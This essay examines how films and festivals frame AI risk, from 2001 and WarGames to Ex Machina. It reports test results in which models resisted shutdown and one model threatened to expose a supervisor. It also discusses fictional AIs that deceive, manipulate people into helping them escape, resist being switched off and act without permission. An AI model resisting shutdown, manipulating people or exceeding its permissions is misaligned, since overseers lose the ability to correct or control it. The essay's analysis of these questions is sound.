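# How Films and Festival Panels Frame AI Risk for General Audiences

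## What it means for a film to frame AI risk

Films about AI risk are feature films and documentaries in which artificial intelligence does serious harm or threatens to. They run from Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills all but one of the crew, to the documentary *The AI Doc* and the drama *Artificial*, which both premiered in 2026. The harms vary by film, from software that makes unfair decisions to a machine that nobody can switch off to human extinction. Few viewers have read any research on these dangers, and for many of them a film, or just its trailer, is probably the longest explanation they will ever get. Much therefore depends on which danger the filmmakers choose and whom they blame for it.

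Communication scholars call this kind of selection *framing*. In *Framing* (1993), Robert Entman defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was American news during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not do all four, and Entman thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

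Entman illustrated the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the cautious programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22 percent did. Filmmakers have more ways to frame a subject than a short written description allows, including music, actors and a two-hour running time. Entman also warned that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence the audience, because people notice and remember what fits the ideas they already hold.

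Here is how the four functions work on a synopsis for an invented film. In one version the film is about a malicious machine:

> An AI that runs a city's hospitals comes to despise its patients and starts killing them. A night nurse must reach the server room and destroy the AI before it takes over every hospital in the country.

In the other it is about careless makers:

> A company sells a city's hospitals an AI that its own engineers have called unsafe, and patients start dying. A night nurse must get the engineers' memos to the press before the company sells the AI to every hospital in the country.

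| | Malicious machine | Careless makers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A machine is murdering patients | A product is killing patients |
| Cause | The machine's contempt for people | Managers who ignored a warning |
| Moral judgement | The machine is evil and the nurse is brave | The managers are guilty and the machine is a faulty product |
| Remedy | Destroy the machine | Publish the memos and stop the sale |

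The deaths, the nurse and the race against time are the same in both versions. But in the first, as far as a viewer can tell, nobody built the machine, so there is no company to sue and no law to pass, and the danger ends when the nurse smashes the servers. From the careless-makers version, a viewer would conclude that a more scrupulous company could have built a safe system, but researchers disagree about whether anyone yet knows how to do that for very capable AI.

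### What films call "AI risk"

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 independent experts sort the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks, such as chatbots) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning the effects of wide use across a society. Filmmakers mix these categories freely. For analyzing films, it is more useful to separate present harms, misuse, loss of control and extinction.

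Some harms from AI are already happening, so describing them requires no forecast. Biased software treats some groups worse than others. Criminals use AI-made text, voices and pictures for fraud and blackmail. People also make deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings that pass for real, including sexual images of people who never agreed to them. The experts call such abuse well documented but say that systematic data on its extent are scarce. They found no early effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

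Misuse is harm that someone intentionally causes using AI. It includes deepfake fraud, and the more serious cases involve cyberattacks and weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Misuse is easy for screenwriters to portray because the villain is a person.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Films tend to confuse it with extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes in a footnote that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, and that outcomes could range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Extinction could also come through misuse, for example if somebody released an engineered disease.

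Which of these a researcher stresses depends a good deal on what he or she expects AI to become. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned of catastrophe for many years. In November 2026 he told TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, that superintelligence, an AI far smarter than all humans, would go catastrophically wrong if people built it with today's methods. He also cited an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, paraphrasing the median answer as about a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". The paraphrase is loose because AI Impacts has asked about extinction together with similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, which some people would survive.

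Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and worries more that a few companies will control the AI through which everyone gets their information. Other sceptics object that talk of doom distracts from existing harms. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among those who have voiced serious concern about existential risk, then argues that a leading case for it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a middle position. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts find loss of control implausible and others find it likely enough to take seriously.

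### The argument for loss of control

The core argument needs no wicked machine. Its best-known version is about chess. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care, and Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, cut the reasoning down to a few lines:

1. Somebody gives a machine a goal, say playing good chess, and the machine picks whatever actions serve that goal.
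2. A machine that is off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off.
3. More resources make for better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro has the robot wanting computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.
4. If people changed its goal it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change.

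None of these steps involves hatred, fear or consciousness, and almost any other simple goal could replace chess. Omohundro makes an exception for a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. Philosophers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the general idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful.

Misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers intended, makes this argument a concern for real systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. A much more capable system with a similar flaw, and with reasons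 to stay on and gather resources, would resist correction of a mistake its makers did not know they had made.

Some early critics found this confused. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the moves it searches through, so more computing power could never lead it to stop someone from unplugging it. That is right about chess programs, but it does not apply to AI agents that write code and use the internet, because they can act on a good part of the world.

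Thorstad's objection is harder to answer. He writes that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him reach many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An advocate of the argument therefore has to show that future systems will care so little about anything else that they would accept a catastrophe to reach their goals. Thorstad thinks examples like the coin do not show this, because they come from very simple systems. He also asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the trials. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This last piece of evidence is weak, because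 a chatbot's reply to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what an agent does in the middle of a task.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A plain instruction to allow it brought two of those three down to 2 percent or less, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted 72 percent of the time. A team at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance vanished in three leading models once the prompt explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that this is far from evidence about catastrophes, which seems fair, though his paper dates from June 2026. By November TVW was reporting that models had in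 some cases broken out of their test environments and hacked real companies. Those incidents make it harder to treat misbehaviour as something that only artificial set-ups produce, but they still fall far short of a system that nobody can ever stop.

### Why this is hard to film

A story usually needs an antagonist, and the argument for AI risk does not supply one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would cause the loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers scenarios from accidents to deliberate releases, and a gradual one in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. The gradual scenario has no single day that would work as a film scene.

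AI risk is also hard to film because software has no face, and a rack of servers looks the same whether the program on it is harmless or not. The filmmaker can add a voice, a lens or a robot body, but each suggests a character with feelings, which the argument does not require. An experiment that Thorstad recounts would be much easier to film because it involves people. Testers let the model Claude 4 read invented emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock, and the model threatened to expose him. The story already has a deadline and a secret, but viewers could easily come away thinking that the danger lies in a scheming personality.

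Documentary makers also cannot show a full AI catastrophe, because none has happened. A film about nuclear war can show Hiroshima, but a film about losing control of AI has to rely on laboratory tests, smaller incidents and people talking about the future.

Framing also involves the number of victims. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that decent people ignore genocide because feeling does not grow in proportion to numbers. A light four times as strong looks only about twice as bright, and Slovic thinks concern for lives levels off in a similar way, or even collapses. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could not "multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million".

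In one experiment, Slovic and two colleagues let people donate up to five dollars to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave far more than those who read statistics about millions of people, and putting the statistics next to Rokia's story reduced what people gave to her. The result may not be robust, because Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with a larger sample and did not find the effect. Slovic also cites other researchers' studies, including one in which Israeli donors gave less for a group of eight sick children than for one child from the group.

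If he is even roughly right, a film about billions of deaths does better to follow one person. Directors have long known this, and the AI films rely on it heavily. But the method suits some dangers better than others. A woman whose face somebody has pasted into a pornographic video can describe what happened to her. Nobody can describe human extinction from experience, so a film about it has to follow someone else, typically a worried parent or a scientist with doubts.

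### How a festival works

Many of these films are first shown at festivals, and the order of events there affects how everyone else hears about them. For the 2026 Sundance festival, programmers chose 90 features from 4,255 submissions, about one in 47, according to Sundance Institute's *2026 Sundance Film Festival Unveils 97 Projects* (2025). Of the 97 projects, which include a few series, 94 were world premieres. The announcement came out six weeks before the festival opened, so for a while the festival's synopsis of two or three sentences was almost the only description the public had of most of these films.

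Film synopses already contain frames. The synopsis for *The Lake*, a documentary about the shrinking Great Salt Lake, begins "An environmental nuclear bomb looms in Utah" and then introduces two scientists and a political insider who race to save their home. It presents a slow change as an imminent disaster and the three people as heroes, but doesn't mention who is using up the water. Programmers also describe films to reporters. Weeks before a documentary about Girl Scouts selling cookies had an audience, programmer Heidi Zwicker told TownLift (2025), a Park City news site, that she could recommend it to anybody. WZID, a New Hampshire radio station, carried an Associated Press interview with the festival's director in *Sundance Film Festival unveils 90 feature films for its last Utah edition*.

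At the premiere a few hundred people see the film in one theatre. The director and some of the cast or subjects then take questions on stage, and experts may discuss the topic on a separate panel. Critics who attend publish reviews within hours or days. Buyers from distributors, the companies that put films into cinemas or onto streaming services, often attend too, and they watch the audience as well as the film. Juries and audiences vote on awards. At Sundance in 2026, people at home could stream part of the programme only from 29 January, two days after the last premieres in Park City, by which time they could already have read the reviews.

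Suppose the hospital film is shown at a festival whose programmer found the machine frightening, so the synopsis is about the machine. After the screening, an engineer in the audience asks about the memos, and the director replies that the company is the real villain. A critic builds her review around that answer, and other writers who have not seen the film repeat it. The distributor that buys the film puts a line from the review on the poster, which millions of people will see, many more than will ever buy a ticket. If the engineer had asked a different question, or the critic had left before the discussion, the poster might have shown a glowing red eye instead.

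A distributor can ignore all this and cut whatever trailer it thinks will sell. Nobody has to check whether the description matches what researchers think. Sundance gives a juried prize, the Alfred P. Sloan prize, for the depiction of science and technology in a feature film, but it goes to one film a year.

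## Computers that turn on their makers, 1968 to 1991

Stories about rebellious machines are older than computers. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with factory-made workers killing almost everyone. Čapek's robots looked like people, so actors could play them, but machines with minds and no human shape were rarer in fiction. As Michigan Public (2023) recounts, the novelist Samuel Butler spent several chapters of *Erewhon* (1872) on self-replicating machines but barely considered that they might become conscious, while H. G. Wells and Jules Verne invented many devices without wills of their own. Between 1968 and 1991, four films and their sequels cast a computer as the threat, and the filmmakers had to give it a voice or a body.

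### HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968)

In Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL appears as a glowing red lens and speaks in the calm voice of the actor Douglas Rain. It reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail, but astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with it. They agree in private to disconnect HAL if it has made a mistake, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, switches off the life support of three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and shuts HAL down piece by piece while it pleads with him.

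Kubrick consulted two scientists who knew about AI as technical advisers, a role that usually gives no control over the finished film. One was Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. In a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled that Kubrick first came to him hoping to use computer graphics throughout the film. Kubrick decided animators were better, and they drew the flickering screens by hand. He also invited Minsky to the studio and asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected good voices but doubted the machines would understand much of what they said.

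Minsky had little influence on HAL's revolt, because Kubrick would not tell him the plot. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, Minsky says he knew only that there would be an intelligent machine. His most visible contribution was a sketch, on the back of an envelope, of mechanical hands for the ship's small pods, one of which HAL uses to kill Poole. Minsky says in *I created part of 2001* that Kubrick built exactly those hands.

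The other adviser was I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Kubrick, but a photograph shows him at the studios in Borehamwood, England, during the production, so the Hollywood trip may be a mistake. The best-known mention of him is in the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the screenplay. The passage, quoted in IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, credits Minsky and Good with showing, in the 1980s, how neural networks could grow themselves. Good later wished Clarke had written "1990s".

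Good (1966) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". That first machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. HAL, by contrast, never improves itself or builds a successor. Nobody seems to have recorded whether Good raised the idea of an intelligence explosion with Kubrick.

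In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Kubrick left open why HAL kills. Early versions had a narrator, but Kubrick gradually cut all the narration, according to Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*. He told Gelmis that the film ran two hours and forty minutes, with only forty minutes of dialogue. Viewers get one clue as HAL shuts down, when a recorded briefing begins to play. Bowman learns from it that, of those awake on board, only HAL had known the mission's real purpose, which concerned a sign of alien life.

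The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* quotes a 1969 interview in which Kubrick attributed HAL's breakdown to an emotional crisis, brought on because HAL could not face the proof that it made mistakes. Clarke, who according to NASA did not see the finished film until the premiere, gave a different explanation. In his novel, HAL's makers built it to process information accurately and then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. The strain causes HAL to make errors, which lead the astronauts to discuss disconnecting it. Clarke returned to this explanation in the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). In Peter Hyams's film version, *2010* (1984), HAL's designer learns that officials in Washington had told HAL to lie, which it would no longer have to do once the crew was dead.

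Clarke's version is close to what researchers now call misalignment. HAL's makers gave it two instructions that seemed compatible to them, and HAL found a way of satisfying both that they would never have approved. The resemblance is not exact, because HAL understood its orders, whereas the coin-collecting agent had learned the wrong goal. Isaac Asimov had already written about a similar conflict in "Runaround" (1942), in which a robot walks in circles because the command to fetch something dangerous exactly balances its instinct for self-preservation. Szczerbakiewicz (2026) quotes that story's three laws of robotics at the start of *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy*, an essay on HAL as a hostile AI assistant.

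Kubrick and Clarke frame the deaths of four of the five astronauts differently. In Kubrick's version, the machine kills them because it cannot bear to be wrong. In Clarke's, secretive officials are to blame, and an honest briefing would have saved the crew. The audience follows Bowman in both, though many viewers feel more for HAL because HAL has the more emotional lines.

The loss-of-control argument supports the film's account of why HAL resists being switched off. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it, and, like Omohundro's chess robot, it cannot do its job once it is off. But the film is wrong about the role of emotion. Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL* quotes Kubrick as wanting to show machines with the same "emotional potentialities" as people, and viewers can easily conclude that a computer without feelings would have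 been safe.

Some researchers admire *2001* anyway. BBVA Foundation's *'2001' and artificial intelligence* (2018) revisits a 2014 interview in which Minsky praised Kubrick's sensitive treatment of speculation about the future and thought a machine like HAL was not so far-fetched. Anders Sandberg, who studied existential risk at Oxford, saw the film on television as a teenager. He told the Museum of the Moving Image's *The Spark* that it mattered that HAL was not "just a clanking robot". The Telluride festival was still showing the film in 2026.

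### *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970)

Joseph Sargent's film is less famous than Kubrick's, but its plot is closer to the argument about AI risk. Dr Charles Forbin designs Colossus, a computer that will control America's nuclear missiles, and engineers seal it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Within hours of the president announcing it on television, Colossus detects a similar Soviet machine, Guardian, and demands a connection. The two computers exchange mathematics until no human can follow them. When the nervous governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other side. The governments give in, but too late to save a Soviet oil complex.

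Everything people try afterwards makes their position worse. Programmers try to overload the computer, and Colossus has them shot. Technicians secretly put dummy parts in the warheads during routine maintenance, and Colossus notices and detonates two missiles in their silos. It orders constant surveillance of Forbin, including in his bedroom. Finally, in a flat synthetic voice, it tells the world, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained."

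The audience follows Forbin, who understands the machine better than anyone and is wrong about it almost from the beginning. Sargent blames him and the politicians who wanted a defence free from human weakness, but offers no remedy. The film ends with Colossus predicting that people will come to love it and Forbin swearing that they never will.

The film is right to give Colossus no grudge. Colossus pursues the goal its makers gave it, acquires another country's computer and missiles because they help, and punishes interference because it would hinder that goal. The makers get peace but lose everything they wanted peace for. Judged by the loss-of-control argument, the film's mistake is sealing Colossus inside a mountain. Forbin's team removes the off switch deliberately, so viewers may conclude that the next team only needs to keep one. But Omohundro's robot has an off switch and would still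 try to stop people from using it.

### *WarGames* (1983) and the president's question

In John Badham's *WarGames*, many officers refuse to launch their missiles in a drill, so the Pentagon removes the officers from the silos and hands the launch procedure to a computer called WOPR. David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, dials into it from his bedroom, thinks he has found a company's unreleased computer games, and chooses one called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR keeps playing after he hangs up, and when he later asks whether this is a game or real, it asks what the difference is. It fills the screens at NORAD, the command centre for North American air defence, with Soviet attacks that don't exist and starts searching for the launch codes.

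In John Badham's *WarGames*, David knows as little as the audience and asks the questions they would ask. This makes the film easy to follow, because other characters can explain everything to a boy who merely wants to play a game. Badham frames the danger as the fault of officials who trusted a computer with a decision that belonged to people. The remedy is a general who waits before striking back.

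The best insight in *WarGames* (1983) is WOPR's confusion of a simulated war with a real one. The computer optimises a score that doesn't depend on whether the cities are real, and it has no hatred or ambition. The officers can't just shut it down, because the silos would treat its silence as a sign that an attack had destroyed NORAD, and would launch their missiles.

The ending of *WarGames* is much less convincing. David has WOPR play tic-tac-toe against itself until it sees that neither side can win. It then runs through every nuclear war plan, concludes that the only winning move is not to play, and offers a game of chess. It has learned that nuclear war can't be won but not that killing people is wrong, so it would presumably still favor a war it could win. A viewer might also think that a dangerous machine will correct itself if somebody shows it the right example in time.

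Of the four films, *WarGames* is the most likely to have affected government policy. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the weekend of its release. Four days later, according to MEL Magazine, he asked a White House meeting of cabinet members and congressmen whether anyone had seen it. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" (Kaplan 2016). A week later Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan had thought.

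Interagency memos and studies followed, and in September 1984, 15 months after the question, Reagan signed the classified directive NSDD-145. According to Modern War Institute, its subject was a national policy on the security of telecommunications and automated information systems. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting government computers. Many in Congress disliked having an intelligence agency in that role, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 moved responsibility for the government's unclassified civilian computers to a standards agency.

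The evidence that the film caused this is decent but narrow, because later accounts mostly repeat one source, *Dark Territory* by Fred Kaplan, a journalist who covers military affairs. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the episode one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, and The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* draws the same connection, but both cite Kaplan, so their agreement adds little.

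If Kaplan's sequence is right, the question started the review. But Vessey needed only a week to learn that the problem was serious, which suggests that specialists already knew. One of them, the RAND Corporation computer scientist Willis Ware, had warned in 1967 about the security of computers that many people could use remotely. Kaplan also reports that the screenwriters phoned Ware to ask whether their plot was plausible. He told them it was, because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends might leave a line open. Ware's warning therefore reached the president through the film, sixteen years after he first gave it. Without the film, something like NSDD-145 would probably still have come, but perhaps later.

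The directive was also about hackers, since Reagan had asked his officials about the boy who broke in. There seems to be no comparable story about the film's other warning, against letting a computer decide on nuclear war. Reagan was a former actor with a taste for films, and *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war, also affected him later that year, so his reaction is a poor guide to how another president would respond to a film.

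### Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991)

Skynet, the computer in James Cameron's *The Terminator*, never appears on screen, and few people who remember the film could say much about it. The film follows Sarah Connor, a waitress in Los Angeles whom a cyborg from 2029 has come to kill because her future son will lead the human resistance. Kyle Reese, the soldier sent back to protect her, explains during a car chase that Skynet was a defence network the military trusted to run everything, and that it became intelligent and decided all people were a threat. The rest of the film is about whether Sarah can escape the cyborg, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger.

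In *Terminator 2*, Cameron added the detail that matters most for the loss-of-control argument. In an explanation that takes less than a minute, another cyborg of the same model, now on Sarah's side, tells her that after the military switched Skynet on, it learned at a geometric rate and became self-aware. When its operators panicked and tried to shut it down, Skynet fired America's missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would destroy its enemies at home.

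The two films also differ in their remedy. In the 1984 film, Sarah crushes one cyborg in a hydraulic press and prepares for a war she cannot prevent. In the 1991 film, an engineer named Miles Dyson is developing the technology in good faith at a company called Cyberdyne. When he learns what it will lead to, he helps Sarah destroy his laboratory and dies doing it. *Terminator 2* is thus about stopping research before anyone builds the machine, although the action scenes make this easy to miss.

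Skynet's reaction to the attempted shutdown is realistic, and so is its use of the Russian missiles, since a clever system would use whatever already exists. The soldiers of the future war are unrealistic. A system able to trick two superpowers into destroying each other would have little need for metal skeletons with rifles, and it would probably not lose to the survivors. But Cameron needed an opponent that Sarah could fight, and people remember the skeleton coming out of the fire.

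Skynet is harder to stop in *Terminator 3* (2003), where the heroes look for its central computer and find that there isn't one, because Skynet is software running on millions of ordinary machines. Its makers had connected it to the military's systems to fight a virus that turns out to be Skynet itself. This is a better loss-of-control story than anything in the first two films, but few people cite it. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet, but a different AI built for cyberwarfare takes its place.

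### Where these films belong among the hopes and fears

Storytellers have imagined more than machines that revolt against people. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. The difference between the hope and the fear in each pair is whether people control the machines.

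| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others through AI | Uprising: AI turning that power on people |

The fourth pair fits nearly all of this material. Colossus, WOPR and Skynet all begin as weapons, and each government loses control of the machine it hoped would give it an advantage. HAL is the exception, since it begins as a colleague. Other pairs play a smaller part. The missile officers in *WarGames* are replaced by a computer early in the film. *Terminator 2* includes an unusual form of the hope of gratification when Sarah watches the friendly cyborg play with her son and decides that it is the best father he has had.

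Software that quietly turns down some people's loan applications fits poorly into any of Cave and Dihal's pairs of hopes and fears. A survey of existing stories covers only what storytellers chose to tell, and films were late to take up this sort of harm. The selection may also reflect who the storytellers were. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler complains that most AI narratives are "written for and by young, white men". *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, a reply to Cave and Dihal, rereads their scheme with gender in mind. HAL, Colossus and WOPR all have men's voices and male designers.

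### The quarrel over the Terminator

Newspapers often illustrate articles about AI risk with the Terminator's metal skeleton, and many researchers wish they would stop, mainly because the image places the danger in the robot's body. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that a misaligned superintelligence would not need a body to cause trouble, only an internet connection. The skeleton's red eyes suggest hatred, which Tegmark's argument does not involve. Engineers and officials may also be embarrassed by a warning that sounds like an action film and stop listening.

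People who care more about present harms also object to the usual AI stories, because a public that expects killer robots may overlook the software that is already making decisions about it. The Royal Society drew on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 to describe the limits of these stories, including their focus on machines with bodies and their tendency toward utopian or dystopian extremes. In *Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public by Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan, about a quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The survey could not show that films were responsible, but they seem the most likely source.

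The journalist Matthew Yglesias defends comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He says that AI alignment plays a major role in the first two films, and that people like talking about good films but not about most AI safety papers. He credits a pseudonymous writer called skluug with the argument that *The Terminator* is a good way to frame a discussion of AI risk. The films are about a military that builds a system it cannot control, and a researcher who says that the danger is "nothing like *The Terminator*" must then explain that AI might kill everyone, which makes the two sound very similar.

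Yglesias concedes that most people who saw the films once, twenty years ago, remember an android getting into fights. This seriously weakens the comparison, which only works if the other person has the same thing in mind. It may still be a useful start for someone who has never thought about AI, provided that the speaker goes on to the part about the plug, which a newspaper picture has no room for.

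## Researchers as advisers, critics and filmmakers, 2013 to 2019

Minsky advised Kubrick without knowing the plot, but researchers became more involved with films between 2013 and 2019. One read a director's script, four used a film's release to draw attention to a newspaper article, and one made a short film. In the same years, screenwriters shifted the danger from missile silos to conversations between two people.

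### *Her* (2013)

Spike Jonze's *Her* has no weapons or villain. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man in near-future Los Angeles who writes personal letters for other people, installs an operating system that calls itself Samantha and is voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Samantha sorts his email, makes him laugh and helps him through a divorce, and they fall in love. Samantha also picks out his best letters and sends them to a publisher. He is delighted, so viewers hardly notice that software with access to all his accounts has acted in his name without permission.

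In Spike Jonze's *Her*, the operating system Samantha keeps learning until Theodore, the man who loves her, can't keep up. When he asks how many other people she is talking to, she says 8,316, and that she is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards all the operating systems leave together for somewhere people cannot follow. Nobody in the film could have stopped them, which makes this a loss of control, but the only harm is heartbreak because Jonze made Samantha kind from the start. An advocate of the loss-of-control argument would say that he has assumed away the difficult part, which is making an AI kind.

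The danger in *Her* is that people will come to depend on a machine that doesn't need them, and that forecast has held up well. Some AI developers took the film as a product idea. When OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the machine in the film, complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers, and the company withdrew it.

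### *Ex Machina* (2014) and its adviser

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, the machine wants something from the man. Garland found the idea for the film while reading about consciousness, including a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. As Garland summarised it for Scientific American, Shanahan proposed treating consciousness as physical until researchers hit a wall of metaphysics, which Shanahan did not expect them to do.

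Holmes reports in *Ex Machina Hidden Easter Egg and Interview with Murray Shanahan* that Garland emailed Shanahan in 2013 and asked him to look at the script. The two met several times. Shanahan told Smith, in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, that his main influence seemed to have come earlier, through his book. Garland thanked him with a joke in the film, where code shown on a screen prints the book's ISBN when run.

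In the film, Nathan, the rich founder of a search company, invites one of his programmers, Caleb, to spend a week at his secluded house giving a Turing test to a robot called Ava. In the usual test, a judge talks to a hidden partner and has to say whether it is a person. Nathan lets Caleb see Ava's metal and mesh, and asks whether he still feels that Ava is conscious. Shanahan later named this version the Garland test.

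Ava and Caleb talk through a glass wall, in sessions that Garland numbers on screen. At first Ava is charming and a little awkward. In the second session, Ava complains that the conversation is one-sided and gets Caleb to talk about himself. Then a power failure stops Nathan's cameras, and Ava warns Caleb that Nathan is not his friend. When the power returns, Ava goes back to small talk as if nothing had happened. Caleb keeps the warning secret from Nathan.

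In the third session Ava puts on a dress and a wig, and imagines going on a date with Caleb to a busy intersection to watch the people. Ava tells him that his face shows he is attracted. Ava later admits to causing the power cuts by overloading the system through the charging plates. Ava then tests Caleb, asking him questions and pointing out when he lies, before asking what will happen to a robot that fails. Caleb doesn't know. Nathan tells him afterwards that he will reuse Ava's mind for the next model and erase its memories. Caleb decides to reprogram the locks so that Ava's next power cut will open the doors.

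Nathan has overheard the plan and is pleased with it. He explains that the real test, beyond the conversations, was whether Ava could escape by using Caleb, her only way out. That required imagination, manipulation and an understanding of what Caleb wanted. But Caleb had changed the locks the night before. Ava gets out, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, and leaves Caleb locked in the house, banging on the glass. In the last scene Ava stands at an intersection, watching people.

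*Ex Machina* illustrates the loss-of-control argument better than films in which AI uses missiles. Ava, the AI, wants to stay switched on and escape. She needs a person's help to do it and abandons him once he is no longer useful, apparently without hating him. Her creator, Nathan, got the behavior he tested for, because he rewarded escape by manipulation and then failed to prepare for it.

Manipulation is also much easier to film than computation. Nathan covers the computing in one short scene, where he shows Caleb a brain made of gel and says he trained it on his search engine's data. The rest of the film relies on two actors' expressions. The audience sees Ava mostly as Caleb does, so Ava's tricks work on them too. People who leave the cinema feeling cheated have learned how it feels to be deceived by an AI, which a lecture could hardly teach them.

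But many viewers took Ava's side. Smith's introduction on Imperial's website describes a robot "psychologically" tortured by its creator. Ratcliffe (2015), writing for the college's student newspaper, asked whether Ava, if conscious, should be entitled to freedom. Viewers who sided with Ava saw a cruel inventor as the problem and freeing the robot as the remedy. Garland had consulted an expert on consciousness, and the film treats that subject most carefully. It treats control less carefully, since Ava has one body and no copies, and needs somebody to open a door. As with HAL, viewers could also conclude that only a conscious machine would be dangerous.

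This is a general weakness of technical advising. The filmmaker picks the adviser and asks the questions, and the adviser comments on what is already in the script. The best-known organised advising service is the Science and Entertainment Exchange, which the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 2008 to connect film and television makers with scientists free of charge. The physicist James Kakalios, for example, helped the makers of the superhero film *Watchmen* (2009) with the quantum mechanics of a glowing blue character. A service like this can help a film get a laboratory or a line of dialogue right, but it cannot make a studio take up a subject.

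### *Transcendence* (2014) and the article that borrowed it

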